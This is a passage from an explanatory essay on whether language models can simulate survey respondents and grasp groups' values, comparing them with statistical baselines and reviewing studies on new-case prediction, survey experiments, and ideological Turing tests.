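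The test finds the nearest simulated person for every real one. Most real people may have a fairly close counterpart even in a bad simulation, so Kumagae and Kaneko look at those who are poorly covered. They take the 95th percentile of these distances, the value that only one person in twenty exceeds. They then divide it by the same figure for the distance from each real person to the nearest other real person. With $H$ for the real people and $G$ for the simulated ones, the respondent coverage gap is

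$$\mathrm{RCG} = \frac{d^{95}_{H \to G}}{d^{95}_{H \to H}}.$$

A value of 1 means the simulated people cover the real ones as well as a new human sample of the same size would. Higher values mean some real people have no close simulated counterpart.

Kumagae and Kaneko drew 100 questions from each of the two American surveys and tested six models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. The models answered one question at a time and saw up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers. Besides the dice and the copula, the comparison included a mixture model, which assumes that a group has two types of people and uses a separate set of dice for each type.

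| | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.001 | 1.000 |
| Copula | 1.041 | 1.091 |
| Mixture of two types | 1.105 | 1.143 |
| Dice | 1.158 | 1.250 |
| Six language models | 1.199–1.275 | 1.277–1.370 |
| The same models, percentages corrected | 1.126–1.150 | 1.178–1.232 |

All six models did worse than the dice. Some produced simulated people who clustered around typical profiles, so none of them resembled real people with unusual combinations of opinions. Others, at least on the election survey, produced people unlike anyone in the human sample.

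The last row is more favorable to the models. Kumagae and Kaneko changed just enough of each model's answers to give every question the right percentages, and all six models then beat the dice. The dice also have the right percentages, so the difference must come from how answers combine within a person. The models evidently had some correct information about this, but the errors in their original percentages had outweighed it. The copula, which takes its correlations from real respondents, still did better than the models.

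Other ways of running the models helped somewhat. Including all of the simulated person's earlier answers in the prompt narrowed the gap for every model on both surveys, and in 2 of the 12 cases the model clearly beat the dice. On the election survey, more reasoning and two larger models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave results about as good as the dice or slightly better. No setting brought any model level with the copula, and neither did simulating more people. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones in the World Values Survey, the dice reached 1.003, because with that many random combinations, some will be close to almost anyone's answers. The three models tested at that scale were still between 1.09 and 1.13.

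The baselines may have had an unfair advantage, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people they were later compared with. In a second analysis, limited to larger groups, they fitted the baselines to 100 people and tested them on 100 others. The copula's figures were then 1.088 and 1.109. Every model did worse than every baseline, except that Llama-3.3-70B tied with the dice on the election survey.

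The respondent coverage gap is a better test of a simulated population than the match score or the Williams measure, because the dice fail it. It is no better as a test of understanding, because the procedure that came closest to passing works just as well without the text of the questions.

### The most similar wording

The first three baselines need human answers to the questions on the test. The fourth needs only a few answers from the person it is simulating, and it uses the wording of the questions, which the copula ignores. It relies on people's tendency to answer similar questions similarly. Someone who agrees that automated cars would make travel more comfortable will probably also agree that riding in one would be pleasant.

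In *LLMs as survey respondents*, Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026) turned this into a procedure. A program combines each question with each possible answer to form a sentence, such as "I agree that automated cars would be pleasant." An embedding model then converts each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. To predict a missing answer, the program picks the sentence whose list is most similar to that of a sentence the person has already endorsed. The procedure relies on an embedding model trained on large amounts of text, but it only compares sentences.

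The study used two surveys, one with 22 questions about automated cars and one with 21 about light electric vehicles. For each respondent, the researchers revealed about 20%, 50% or 80% of the answers and hid the rest. Three language models, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT 5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small, received the same revealed answers.

On the survey about automated cars, all three models beat word similarity at every level. On the other survey their lead was smaller. Gemini was clearly ahead with 50% and 80% of answers known, and GPT with 50%. With 20% known, which is about four answers, no model was clearly better than word similarity at predicting individual answers. Word similarity even came slightly closer to the overall pattern of relations between questions, scoring 0.95 with the better of two embedding models, compared with 0.87 to 0.91 for the language models. (A score of 1 would be a perfect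 match.)

Similar wording could explain some of the models' success, but probably not all of it. The models beat the procedure in most conditions, and in Ma and Powell's study GPT-4o predicted answers just as well from statements with dissimilar wording.

Both of Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl's surveys are about vehicles, and many of the questions are near-paraphrases of one another. Word similarity should work less well for values, because the wording of a question about guns gives little indication of how it relates to one about climate change. A tie on a values survey would therefore be more surprising.

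### Whether a model could hold the answer key

Although a language model isn't given survey results at the start of a test, its training data may include them, which is called contamination. Pew, the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey publish percentages, and researchers can download many of the individual answers. The training data may therefore contain everything needed to build the first three baselines. A model that had memorised enough of this data could recall the answers instead of working them out.

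Data from the survey on automated cars are freely available online, while data from the survey on light electric vehicles are not. When 20% or 50% of answers were known, the language models did better on the public survey, but word similarity did about equally well on both. If the light electric vehicle survey were harder to predict, word similarity should have done worse on it too. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl suggest that the models had memorised answers to the public survey or to others like it, and relied on general word meanings where they had no such material. They also point out that automated cars are a much more popular research topic, so the models may have learned more about what people think of them without having seen this survey. Two surveys aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

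In their August study, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested whether models had memorised the questionnaire. Even the best model could recall at most 4.7% of the questions word for word, and how much a model recalled had no relation to its score. This makes contamination an unlikely explanation for the models' scores on the Lithuanian survey. But the study tested recall of only the questions, and a model might remember that 62% of people agreed with something without remembering the question's wording.

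Some evidence suggests that models aren't repeating memorised survey results, at least when they play a role. A model that had memorised the World Values Survey and used what it remembered would match it about as well as the dice do. In Kumagae and Kaneko's study, the models' uncorrected percentages were an average distance of 0.31 to 0.45 from the human distributions, compared with 0.09 for the dice. But Meister and colleagues showed that models can state percentages more accurately than they reproduce them in simulated answers, so a model may have memorised figures that it doesn't use when it answers as a persona.

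Chen and colleagues note that memorised survey results should help a model match group shares but wouldn't explain its failures with individuals. They used only recent years of the General Social Survey to reduce the problem. A stronger precaution is to use a survey that was unpublished when the model was trained. The 2025 German election survey in Ahnert and colleagues' study met that condition for most of their models, and the percentages the models stated still matched the results fairly closely. So memorisation can't fully explain good match scores. But for any particular question from a famous survey, it's usually unknown whether a model recalled the answer or inferred it.

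### What a tie can show

Suppose two students both get 81% on an exam, and the teacher learns that one of them had the answers to a very similar exam. The teacher can no longer treat 81% as proof that a student understands the subject, but hasn't learned how the other student got the same mark.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted the copula to completed questionnaires from 163 employees, while the best language model received a short profile of each person and the questions. The two scored the same, so the score can't distinguish copying from understanding, but this doesn't show that the model copies.

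Probabilities make this precise. Let $s$ be the score, $U$ the hypothesis that the model understands the group and $C$ the hypothesis that it only copies associations. Then

$$\frac{P(U \mid s)}{P(C \mid s)} = \frac{P(s \mid U)}{P(s \mid C)} \times \frac{P(U)}{P(C)}.$$

If copying would produce the score about as often as understanding would, the first fraction on the right is close to 1, and the score should barely change what someone believes about the model. Statistical baselines are useful because they show that $P(s \mid C)$ can be high.

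How high the bar is for a language model depends on what the model could copy from. If it had seen the survey's results, it might have passed the same way the baselines did. If it hadn't, it couldn't have copied the associations from those results as the copula did, and its tie with the copula is rather impressive, since it had to get from other sources what the copula got from 163 questionnaires. What it learned from those sources may still have been shallow. A model can learn from ordinary text that people who call themselves engaged at work also tend to report performing well, without having any explanation of why.

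Word similarity is the fairest comparison because it used the same few answers from each person as the models did, and no one else's. Its results therefore show how far a shallow method gets with the same information. The models usually did better, which is modest evidence that they use more than similar wording. They could be drawing on an understanding of how the opinions are related, or on other associations they picked up in training.

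Losing to a baseline doesn't prove that a model lacks understanding, either. In their October study, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested fourteen models that return a probability for each point on the scale. All fourteen predicted each employee's answers worse than the plain percentages of other employees' answers did. But even a regression the researchers fitted to real employees' profiles and answers improved on those percentages by only 1.0%. Age, job and sector hardly affect how a person answers these questions, so even someone who understood the workforce perfectly would have had little basis for predicting individual answers. The same is probably true of much of Chen and colleagues' test, since the demographics they supplied are weak predictors of many opinions.

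I think the ties and defeats therefore mainly show a problem with the tests. Anyone who wants to cite a match score, a Williams score or a coverage gap as evidence of understanding first has to explain why dice or a copula can do so well on it.

None of these scores measures how well a procedure predicts answers about a new case. The dice, the lookup table and the copula could not predict answers about the healthy person who is tired of life until a pollster had asked people about that case. Word similarity could make a prediction without new polling, but it would probably repeat the respondent's answer about the terminally ill patient, because that question has the most similar wording.

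## Whether a model can predict the group's answers to new cases

To predict a group's answer to a question that no table of results covers, a model has to generalize from something else it knows about the group, and knowing the members' reasons for their other answers would help a great deal. Suppose most people in a farming district reject a national limit on how much water they may pump, because they think the district should run its own affairs. Anyone who knows this reason can guess what they will think of a national school curriculum, but knowing only the percentage who reject the limit isn't enough.

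### How new a case is

The group's answer to a case can be easy to predict even if the case is new to the model. The table lists new cases roughly in order of difficulty, each with a method that might produce the right answer without using the group's reasons.

| New case | What might work without the reasons |
|---|---|
| A known question in different words | Recognizing the paraphrase and repeating the old percentage |
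| A new question on a familiar topic | Copying the answer to the most similar question |
| A new topic, or a group missing from the training data | Associations from elsewhere, such as what conservatives or young people usually say |
| An event after the model's training data ended | The position that the group's party usually takes on such events |
| A dilemma in which two of the group's values conflict | Very little |

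Answers to dilemmas are hard to predict because separate questions about two values don't show which one people put first. Suppose 80% of the farmers say the district should make its own decisions, and 80% say nobody should go without drinking water. The district council then votes to cut off households that can't pay, and the national government offers to overrule it. Given those percentages, a large majority of the farmers could either welcome the offer or reject it. A model can predict their answer only if it captures how much weight they give each value when they can't have both.

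The order is approximate. A question about this month's tax plan is new, but a model may be able to answer it using only the party's view of last year's plan.

### New questions and new groups

Suh and colleagues tested the middle of this range with the models they had fine-tuned on Pew's answer shares. They left whole Pew surveys out of training, so that some topics were new, and also tested the models on questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs. The table gives the average Wasserstein distances between the human answers and those of Llama 3 70B, the largest of their four models. A lower distance means a closer match.

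| | Left-out Pew surveys | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread of answers | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Best prompt, no fine-tuning | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Fresh draw from the human respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Before fine-tuning, the model's predictions were about 27% of the way from an even spread across the answer options to a fresh human sample on both surveys. Afterwards they were about 57% of the way on Pew's questions and 64% on the General Social Survey's. Since the model did no worse on the General Social Survey, it must have learned more than Pew's style of question.

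The training data covered 22 groups, none of them defined by age. For a smaller model, Llama 2 7B, fine-tuning still removed 44.7% of the avoidable error (the distance beyond what a fresh human sample would have) on age groups, compared with 46.7% on the groups it had trained on. But a model that got better at predicting Americans in general would improve for every group, so Suh and colleagues also checked whether naming a particular group in the prompt changed the answers in the right way. They compared the answers of real people at each of six education levels with the model's answers for every level. The further the level in the prompt was from the real one, the worse the match, just as real groups differ more when their education levels are further apart. The model showed no such pattern before fine-tuning.

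That is good evidence that the model uses the group's description. It is weaker evidence that the model understands the group's values, because the training data included people near the bottom and top of the educational scale, and the model could have estimated the answers for most levels in between by interpolating a gradual change in opinion.

Fine-tuning might also have taught the models to report information they already had. Pew had published the results of the left-out surveys before Meta released Llama 3. Three of the models made 72–78% of their total improvement with a quarter of the training data, as one would expect if they mainly had to learn how to answer. But most kinds of training have diminishing returns. Suh and colleagues say they don't know why their models generalize so well or when they might fail to.

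Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, fine-tuned models on the World Values Survey to predict the answers of whole countries. Training improved predictions for countries and questions that were not in the training data, but even the best models struggled with them, especially the new questions.

### From some values to others

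Researchers can tell a model what people value and see what it infers, instead of training it on answer shares. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) started with real people's answers to a small set of World Values Survey questions. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel use these questions to map countries on two axes, from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival to self-expression. Abels and colleagues turned each answer into a short description of the person's outlook, had a model answer other survey questions as that person, and averaged the results over many people from the same country.

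The test covered 12 recent models, including GPT-5.4, and ten countries, nine of them at the edges of the map. In most combinations of model and country, the model predicted the country's average answers better from the value descriptions than from the country's name or from the person's age, education and similar facts. Predictions improved most for countries such as Ghana, which probably appear less in training data.

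This is fairly close to what generalizing from values should look like, and two details support this. The models did substantially better with the descriptions than with survey answers given directly as examples, so putting the values into words seems to have helped them draw the right conclusions. Adding the person's nationality made only a modest difference, so the models probably weren't relying mainly on national stereotypes.

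A statistical model can also predict some answers from others, but in their main comparison Abels and colleagues compared the value descriptions only with other prompts. They do cite Miranda and Balbi (2025), who found in American data that a language model given people's value positions predicted aggregate answers better than random forests, a standard machine learning method. Abels and colleagues also took all of their questions from a published survey, so although the prompt didn't contain the answers to the new cases, the models may have been trained on the survey's results.

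The averages were also better than the distributions behind them. Simulated people from one country gave much more similar answers than real ones do. Abels and colleagues corrected this with the formula

$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T}\, e^{\beta r_k},$$

where $p_k$ is the model's probability for option $k$, $r_k$ is the option's number on the answer scale, and $q_k$ is the corrected probability. Raising $T$ above 1 spreads the answers out, and $\beta$ is whatever number keeps the average where it was. This brought the distributions much closer to the human ones. However, $T$ comes from human answers to the other questions, so the survey supplied the missing variety. The model hadn't worked out for itself how much people in Ghana disagree with one another.

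### What changes people's minds

The strongest evidence that models can predict new results comes from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly divide participants into groups, show the groups different messages, and compare their average answers. The difference between those averages is the message's effect. Predicting it requires judging which considerations influence people's answers, which is closer to knowing their reasons than knowing what percentage chose each answer.

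Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, collected 70 such experiments, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. All used nationally representative American samples and were preregistered, meaning that the researchers had recorded their plans beforehand. The team gave GPT-4 the messages, the questions and profiles of imaginary participants. According to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, in the German newspaper taz, the profiles included education, ethnicity, party and ideology. The team then calculated the effects from the simulated answers in the same way as from real ones.

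The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects, and 0.90 for unpublished studies, which couldn't have been in the training data. In the final paper, the correlation also stayed high for studies that hadn't been published or posted online before GPT-4's training data ended. Exposure to the results during training therefore can't explain the success, although many of the messages may have resembled ones that researchers had tested before.

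GPT-4 was less accurate about the sizes of the effects, which a correlation doesn't measure. In a commentary, Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology notes that GPT-4 overestimated effects by about a factor of two. Someone could correct for this by dividing by that factor, but would need real results to find it. The newspaper taz reports that people's forecasts were also too high. Similarly, the volunteers in Graham and colleagues' study got the direction of every moral difference right but exaggerated its size.

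*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024), a large set of replications in psychology and management, had a similar result. Measured on a standard scale, effects were roughly two to three times as large among simulated participants as among people. Models also produced significant effects in 68–83% of the cases where the original researchers had found none. Some of these false effects may arise because simulated people vary too little. A difference between two groups is statistically significant if it is large compared with the differences within them, so when everybody in a group answers almost alike, even a tiny gap between the groups can be significant.

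Ashokkumar and colleagues also looked at subgroups. According to Bickley, GPT-4 generally did well across demographic groups, but somewhat better for white and Republican samples. Most of the evidence is still about Americans as a whole, and a message can influence people for reasons that have little to do with any one group's values.

GPT-4 was less accurate on a second collection of 15 megastudies, which test many interventions at once, but it was still about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of experts. Combining its predictions with human forecasts gave better results than either alone, so people and the model probably made partly different mistakes.

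Models evidently find it much easier to predict answers to a new version of a known experiment than to a new experiment. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on the individual answers of 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. According to the published abstract, their best model's fit to people's answers improved by 36% in studies it had not seen. The improvement was 71% when the model had already trained on other conditions of the same study.

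Researchers can make sure a question is new by writing it themselves. TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 predicted the overall pattern of answers to new personality questions months before anyone had answered them. Some of the invented traits came from an oven manual. GPT-4 could hardly have memorized the results, but personality questions are about what people are like, and the answers may reveal little about what people value.

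### Questions about new events

A model that simulates people well in experiments may not do so elsewhere. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls it "heuristic" to treat simulated people as interchangeable with real ones because the simulations did well in a related setting. Pew has now compared the two on current events, and the simulations did worse than in the experiments.

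Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) covers three surveys from January, March and April 2026, whose topics included military action in Venezuela and Iran and the annexation of Greenland. Each survey had between about 3,400 and 6,700 respondents, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026). For each respondent, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 answer as a "digital twin", a persona with an extended profile of that person. Anthropic released the model in February, so its training data can't have included the March and April results.

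The twins' percentages were off by 12 points on average. On a yes/no question that splits people evenly, that would mean predicting 62% instead of 50%. The error was 16.1 points for Republicans and Republican leaners, 15.1 for Black adults, 13.6 for Democrats and Democratic leaners, and 11.9 for college graduates. Republicans were among the groups that GPT-4 had predicted slightly better in the experiments. The models and methods differ, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, since a model might correctly predict which arguments persuade Republicans and still be wrong about how many of them already hold a view.

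Not all of this error comes from new events. The April survey also asked about sleep habits, and the March survey, which had the largest error at 14.7 points, included questions testing knowledge of the Constitution and international affairs. A model that can answer such questions correctly may give fewer wrong answers than people do. Meister and colleagues also found that models tend to do worse when they simulate individuals than when they state a group's percentages, so the twins' results may understate how well Opus 4.6 can predict American opinion.

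Some predictions about recent policies were good. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists the January questions on which Opus 4.6 or OpenAI's GPT-5.1 came within five points, including one about pausing visa applications from people in 75 countries and one about whether immigration officers may hide their faces while working. The policies were new, but Americans had argued about immigration for years, and a model that applied each party's usual position would have done well.

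That method fails when an event doesn't follow the usual party lines. For example, in *Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-based Political Issue Polling*, Sanders, Ulinich and Schneier (2023) asked ChatGPT about American involvement in the war in Ukraine. Russia had invaded after the model's training data ended. ChatGPT applied old party patterns to the new war and got the parties' positions wrong.

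It isn't clear how much a failure like this reveals about understanding. An American cut off from the news might have made the same mistake despite knowing both parties well, because positions on a war depend on who is fighting, who is president and what party leaders say. Researchers can test whether the model lacked news or understanding by describing the event in the prompt. If the model then predicts the new division correctly, it only lacked the facts, but if it still repeats the old one, it probably had little more than the old association.

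### When a few words reverse the answer

Most new questions are poor tests of understanding because a model would make the same prediction whether it applied the group's reasons or superficially compared the question with old ones. Questions for which these two methods give different predictions are better tests.

Suppose 70% of people in each of two farming districts disagree with the statement "The national government should be allowed to limit how much water farmers pump." In one, the home-rule district, opponents think local people should decide local matters. In the other, the property district, they think the water under a farmer's land belongs to the farmer. A researcher then asks three new questions. The last two columns show the answers that each group's reason implies.

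| New statement | Most similar wording | Home-rule district | Property district |
|---|---|---|---|
| The national government should have the power to cap farmers' use of water. | 70% no | 70% no | 70% no |
| The district council should be allowed to limit how much water farmers pump. | 70% no | At least 70% yes | 70% no |
| The national government should choose the textbooks for the district's schools. | No close match | At least 70% no | Can't tell |

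The statement about the council is the most useful of the three. It differs from the original by only a few words, so a procedure that copies the answer to the most similar question predicts 70% no in both districts. A model that has learned the reasons predicts a reversal in the home-rule district and no change in the property district. The reworded statement tests for the opposite error, because a model that changes its answer there depends on wording that doesn't matter to either group. The textbook statement tests whether the model can apply the home-rule district's reason to a different topic.

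The researcher then has to ask the farmers, since people don't always follow their own principles. Suppose support in the home-rule district rises from 30% for national limits to 75% for limits set by the council. The model's movement can be compared with theirs:

$$m = \frac{\text{change in the model's prediction}}{\text{change in the group's answers}}.$$

If the model's prediction rises from 30% to 40%, $m$ is 10/45, or about 0.22. Copying the old answer gives 0 and a perfect prediction gives 1. A model that treated every farmer as perfectly consistent would go from 30% to 100%, making $m$ about 1.56. It would use the right reason but overstate how strictly real people apply it, like the simulated partisans in Bang and colleagues' study.

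*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind on moral judgments. The researchers changed a few words in descriptions of people's actions so that the meaning changed greatly, then collected new ratings from people and from models. People's ratings moved much more than the models' did. The study tested moral judgment in general, not the judgments of a group with known values, but it shows that similar wording can mislead models even when the change in meaning is plain to people.

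In the experiments, by contrast, GPT-4 predicted changes about twice as large as the real ones, so $m$ was around 2, compared with well below 1 in Schröder and colleagues' study. A likely reason is that the messages in an experiment differ in obvious ways, and a model playing a participant has little else to react to. When only a few words change, the rest of the text still supports the old answer. If that is right, models react too strongly to considerations that stand out and too weakly to ones that don't, and someone who understood a group would not consistently make either mistake. Newer models may also handle small changes better than the ones Schröder and colleagues tested.

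None of these studies was designed around a dilemma in which two of a group's own values conflict. The farming example could be extended to include one. A researcher would first ask the farmers about home rule and drinking water separately, then collect predictions of their answers about the council that cuts off poor households, and only then ask them about that council.

### Whether good predictions are only better correlations

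Even a model that passes all these tests may not understand the group's values. Bickley argues that good predictions of people's responses don't show that a system understands them, because sophisticated pattern-matching could produce the same predictions. He cites Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett's warning about "illusions of understanding", in which people overestimate what they have learned from a system's useful output.

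Whether this is a strong objection depends on what kind of pattern the system matches. Here is a very simple way to predict a group's answer to a new question $q$ from its answers to old questions $q_1, q_2$ and so on:

$$\hat{P}(\text{yes} \mid q) = \sum_k s(q, q_k)\, P(\text{yes} \mid q_k).$$

The weights $s(q, q_k)$ measure how similar each old question is to the new one, and they add up to 1. Suppose 30% of the home-rule district accept national limits on pumping, 80% accept that the district council may set bus fares, and we want to predict how many will let the council limit pumping. If similarity depends mostly on the topic, the pumping question might get a weight of 0.9 and the bus question 0.1, which gives a prediction of 35%. If it depends mostly on who decides, the weights might be reversed, which gives 75%.

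Both predictions come from the same formula, which uses only old answers and a measure of similarity, but the weights that give 75% reflect the district's reason. A model that weighted questions this way across water, buses, schools and policing would treat cases alike when the farmers do, and for the same reason. On the dispositional account, doing this across a wide enough range of topics is all that generalizing from a group's values involves. The important question is then whether the model has found the feature the farmers care about, and calling its method "only correlation" adds little.

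I think this reply is right but incomplete, because it is hard to know whether a model has found that feature or another that usually accompanies it. In the home-rule district's questions about pumping, textbooks and bus fares, the words "district council" appear whenever local people would be in charge. A model could correctly predict whether most of these farmers would say yes or no to each question just by learning that they mostly say yes when those words appear and no when they don't.

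A further case can show whether the model's predictions depend on the farmers' reason or on the wording of the question. Suppose the national government dismisses the elected council and appoints a new one from the capital, which is still called the district council. The researcher then asks whether this council should be allowed to limit pumping. The farmers' reason now implies that they should answer no. If the model predicts that 75% will say yes, it was relying on the words "district council".

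## Whether a model can explain the group's reasons

Suppose two towns vote to keep their shops closed on Sundays. Most voters in one town want shop workers to have a day at home with their families, while most in the other think the day belongs to God. A model might predict both towns' answers correctly, even on new questions, by using some feature that just happens to correlate with these reasons. An obvious way to find out more is to ask the model why people voted as they did.

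The explanation must give the voters' reasons, not the model's own moral views, so even a strong argument for Sunday closing is a wrong explanation if nobody in the town has ever thought of it. The explanation also has to be specific. Kierans and colleagues point out that equal shares, shares in proportion to contributions, and a fair procedure are all forms of fairness, although they can divide the same money differently. Saying that a group cares about fairness therefore explains very little about its view on taxes.

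### Ways to check an explanation

Some surveys let people write why they chose an answer. Researchers can sort these replies by type of reason, do the same with many explanations from the model, and compare how often each type appears. For example, half the townspeople might mention workers' families, a third quiet streets, and the rest tradition. This is more informative than comparing yes and no answers, but it still only tests whether the frequencies match, so a table of the published reasons and their shares would get a perfect score.

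Researchers can also let members judge by showing townspeople a mix of explanations from their neighbors and the model, and asking which ones could be their own. Members may notice a false tone or emphasis that is lost when researchers sort replies into categories.

Researchers can also ask the model what change in the facts would change the group's mind, and then ask the group about that case. For the town that cares about workers, the model might name a shop that runs without staff. If the explanation is right, support for Sunday opening should rise a lot in that town when people consider such a shop, and hardly at all in the religious town. A model can't easily pass this test by repeating familiar phrases, because it has to answer before anyone has asked the townspeople.

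### Members' own words and outsiders' imitations

A model may give reasons that sound right to outsiders but not to the group's own members. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, looked for this problem in free-text answers, recruiting 3,200 people and covering 16 American groups defined by race, gender, age or disability. For each group, they collected answers from members, imitations by people outside the group, and answers from four models told to speak from a member's perspective. The models dated from 2023 and included GPT-4.

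They first deleted words that named the group, so that these couldn't decide the result. One of their six measures then used an embedding model to find, for each of the model's answers, the member's answer and the outsider's imitation that were closest in meaning. With $m_1, \dots, m_n$ for the model's answers, $I$ for the members' answers, $O$ for the imitations and $d$ for the distance between two answers, the comparison comes to

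$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[\min_{i \in I} d(m_k, i) - \min_{o \in O} d(m_k, o)\right].$$

A positive $\Delta$ means the model's answers are closer to the imitations. The other measures compared shared words, average distances, or ratings of the answers on a five-point scale.

The table shows how often the models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations. Six measures and four models make 24 comparisons per question, and there were two political questions for each group.

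| Group | "What is it like to be…" | Political questions |
|---|---|---|
| White people | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| People with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary people | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

On the political questions, the models' answers as women and as members of Generation Z were also closer to the imitations in more than half of the comparisons. In one answer given as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 explained its view of immigration partly by its inability to see images of crowds at the border. This is a strange reason for a blind person to give, though a sighted person might imagine that blindness affects someone's politics in this way.

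Wang and colleagues suggest that the training data causes the problem. People seldom mention their own group when they write, so text that names a group often comes from outsiders. To test a remedy based on this idea, they replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre. The models' answers for Black men and women often moved closer to what members of those groups had written, although there were exceptions and the names helped less for white people. At least some of the models therefore had better information about these groups than their answers to the labels showed.

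The models' answers were also less varied than members' answers on nearly every measure. When asked what it is like to be non-binary, the models repeatedly mentioned other people ignoring their pronouns. Real respondents described more complicated situations. One, for example, uses both "he" and "they". Making the word choice more random didn't solve this, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's. A model with this fault might describe a group's most common reason fairly well but miss the members who hold the same view for another reason.

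The results may not apply to current models, although Wang and colleagues predict that the faults will persist as long as developers train models in the same basic way. Their measures also compare the general content of answers, but two people can write very similar paragraphs about immigration and still differ on the one consideration that decides their vote. Resembling an outsider is not always bad either, since some outsiders know a group well enough to speak for it convincingly.

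### Passing as a member

In *The ideological turing test*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2011) proposed a test of this ability, a variation on Turing's game in which a person tries to pass as a supporter of a view they reject. EA Forum's *Ideological Turing test* defines it as a test of whether someone can state opposing views as clearly and persuasively as the people who hold them.

In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) ran a version of this in Britain on veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. They recruited 600 people, 100 from each side of each topic, to write three reasons someone on their own side might give and three someone on the other side might. Other participants then rated how strongly they agreed with the reasons. A vegan passed, for example, if non-vegans agreed with the vegan's reasons for eating meat at least as much as with reasons from real meat-eaters.

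Brand and colleagues found high levels of mutual understanding on all three topics. People who passed were also less likely to consider their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational. However, people can agree with a reason that isn't why they hold their view. A vegan who gave up meat for the sake of animals may also agree that a vegan diet is better for the climate. A model could pass by listing arguments that almost everyone on a side accepts, without identifying the ones that persuaded them.

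Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* reports a version of the test in which readers try to detect the impostors. In 2019, a group of 902 American partisans each wrote at least 100 words beginning "I'm a Republican because" or "I'm a Democrat because". Half told the truth and half pretended to belong to the other party. Another 746 partisans each read 16 of these statements and guessed which were real, with a bonus for correct guesses.

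The researchers measured how well readers told the two apart with

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $H$ is the share of real statements that readers called real, $F$ is the share of fake statements that they called real, and $z$ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. If readers call 70% of both kinds real, $d'$ is 0, which is no better than guessing. Readers from both parties scored close to 0, even on statements supposedly from their own side. Democrats were no better at recognizing real Democrats than Republicans were.

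A statistical program got about 70% right, so the fake statements differed from the real ones in ways that readers didn't notice. Wang and colleagues' measures might therefore pick up differences between a model's answer and members' answers that no member would care about. But members might also accept an explanation that is subtly wrong.

In May 2024 the same researchers gave GPT-4 the reader's task with 48 statements, and it was even more inclined than people to believe that a statement was real. This tested whether a model can recognize a member of a group, but explaining the group's reasons is closer to the writer's task. A model that wrote the statements would have a good chance of fooling readers, since ordinary partisans fooled them with a hundred words. Snoswell and colleagues found seven studies in which judges compared models' moral responses with people's, and in several the judges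 rated the models' responses at least as highly. Those judges assessed moral reasoning in general, so their ratings don't show whether members of a particular group would recognize the reasons as theirs.

A short statement is probably too easy a test. Americans constantly hear both parties' slogans, and someone who has heard enough of them can write a convincing paragraph without knowing how the ideas are connected. Follow-up questions would make the test harder. A voter from the religious town could ask the writer about a shop without staff, or about a bakery that wants to open on Sundays to feed the poor. *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025) uses a debate format in which people defend either their own side or the opposite one. The format is meant to reduce hostility, but it could also show whether a model can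 keep arguing as a member of the group would when questioned.

### Reasons that don't change with the group

If a model knows why different groups hold their views, its explanations should change when the group does. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, had models write down such considerations before answering. Their method, CLAIMSIM, has three steps:

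1. For each fact about a person, such as sex, education or religion, the model writes five claims that bear on the survey question.
2. The model summarizes the claims for each fact, pointing out where they agree and where they conflict.
3. The model reads the summaries and the person's profile, reasons step by step, and picks an answer.

Yu and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 and Qwen 3 on 16 World Values Survey questions about gender, politics and religion, using the profiles of 100 real respondents. The models' answers became more varied, and in five of nine combinations of model and topic, their distribution was closer to the human one than when the models were asked directly. Accuracy for individuals didn't improve overall. On gender, for instance, GPT-4o-mini chose the person's exact answer 40% of the time when asked directly and 30% of the time with the claims. None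 of the methods did much better than chance.

The claims are more informative than the scores. On half of the questions, the models took the same side for every kind of person. For example, their claims always favored video surveillance in public places. Such claims can't explain why one group supports surveillance more than another does. Yu and colleagues think that training models to give widely acceptable answers makes it hard for them to speak for people who disagree with those answers.

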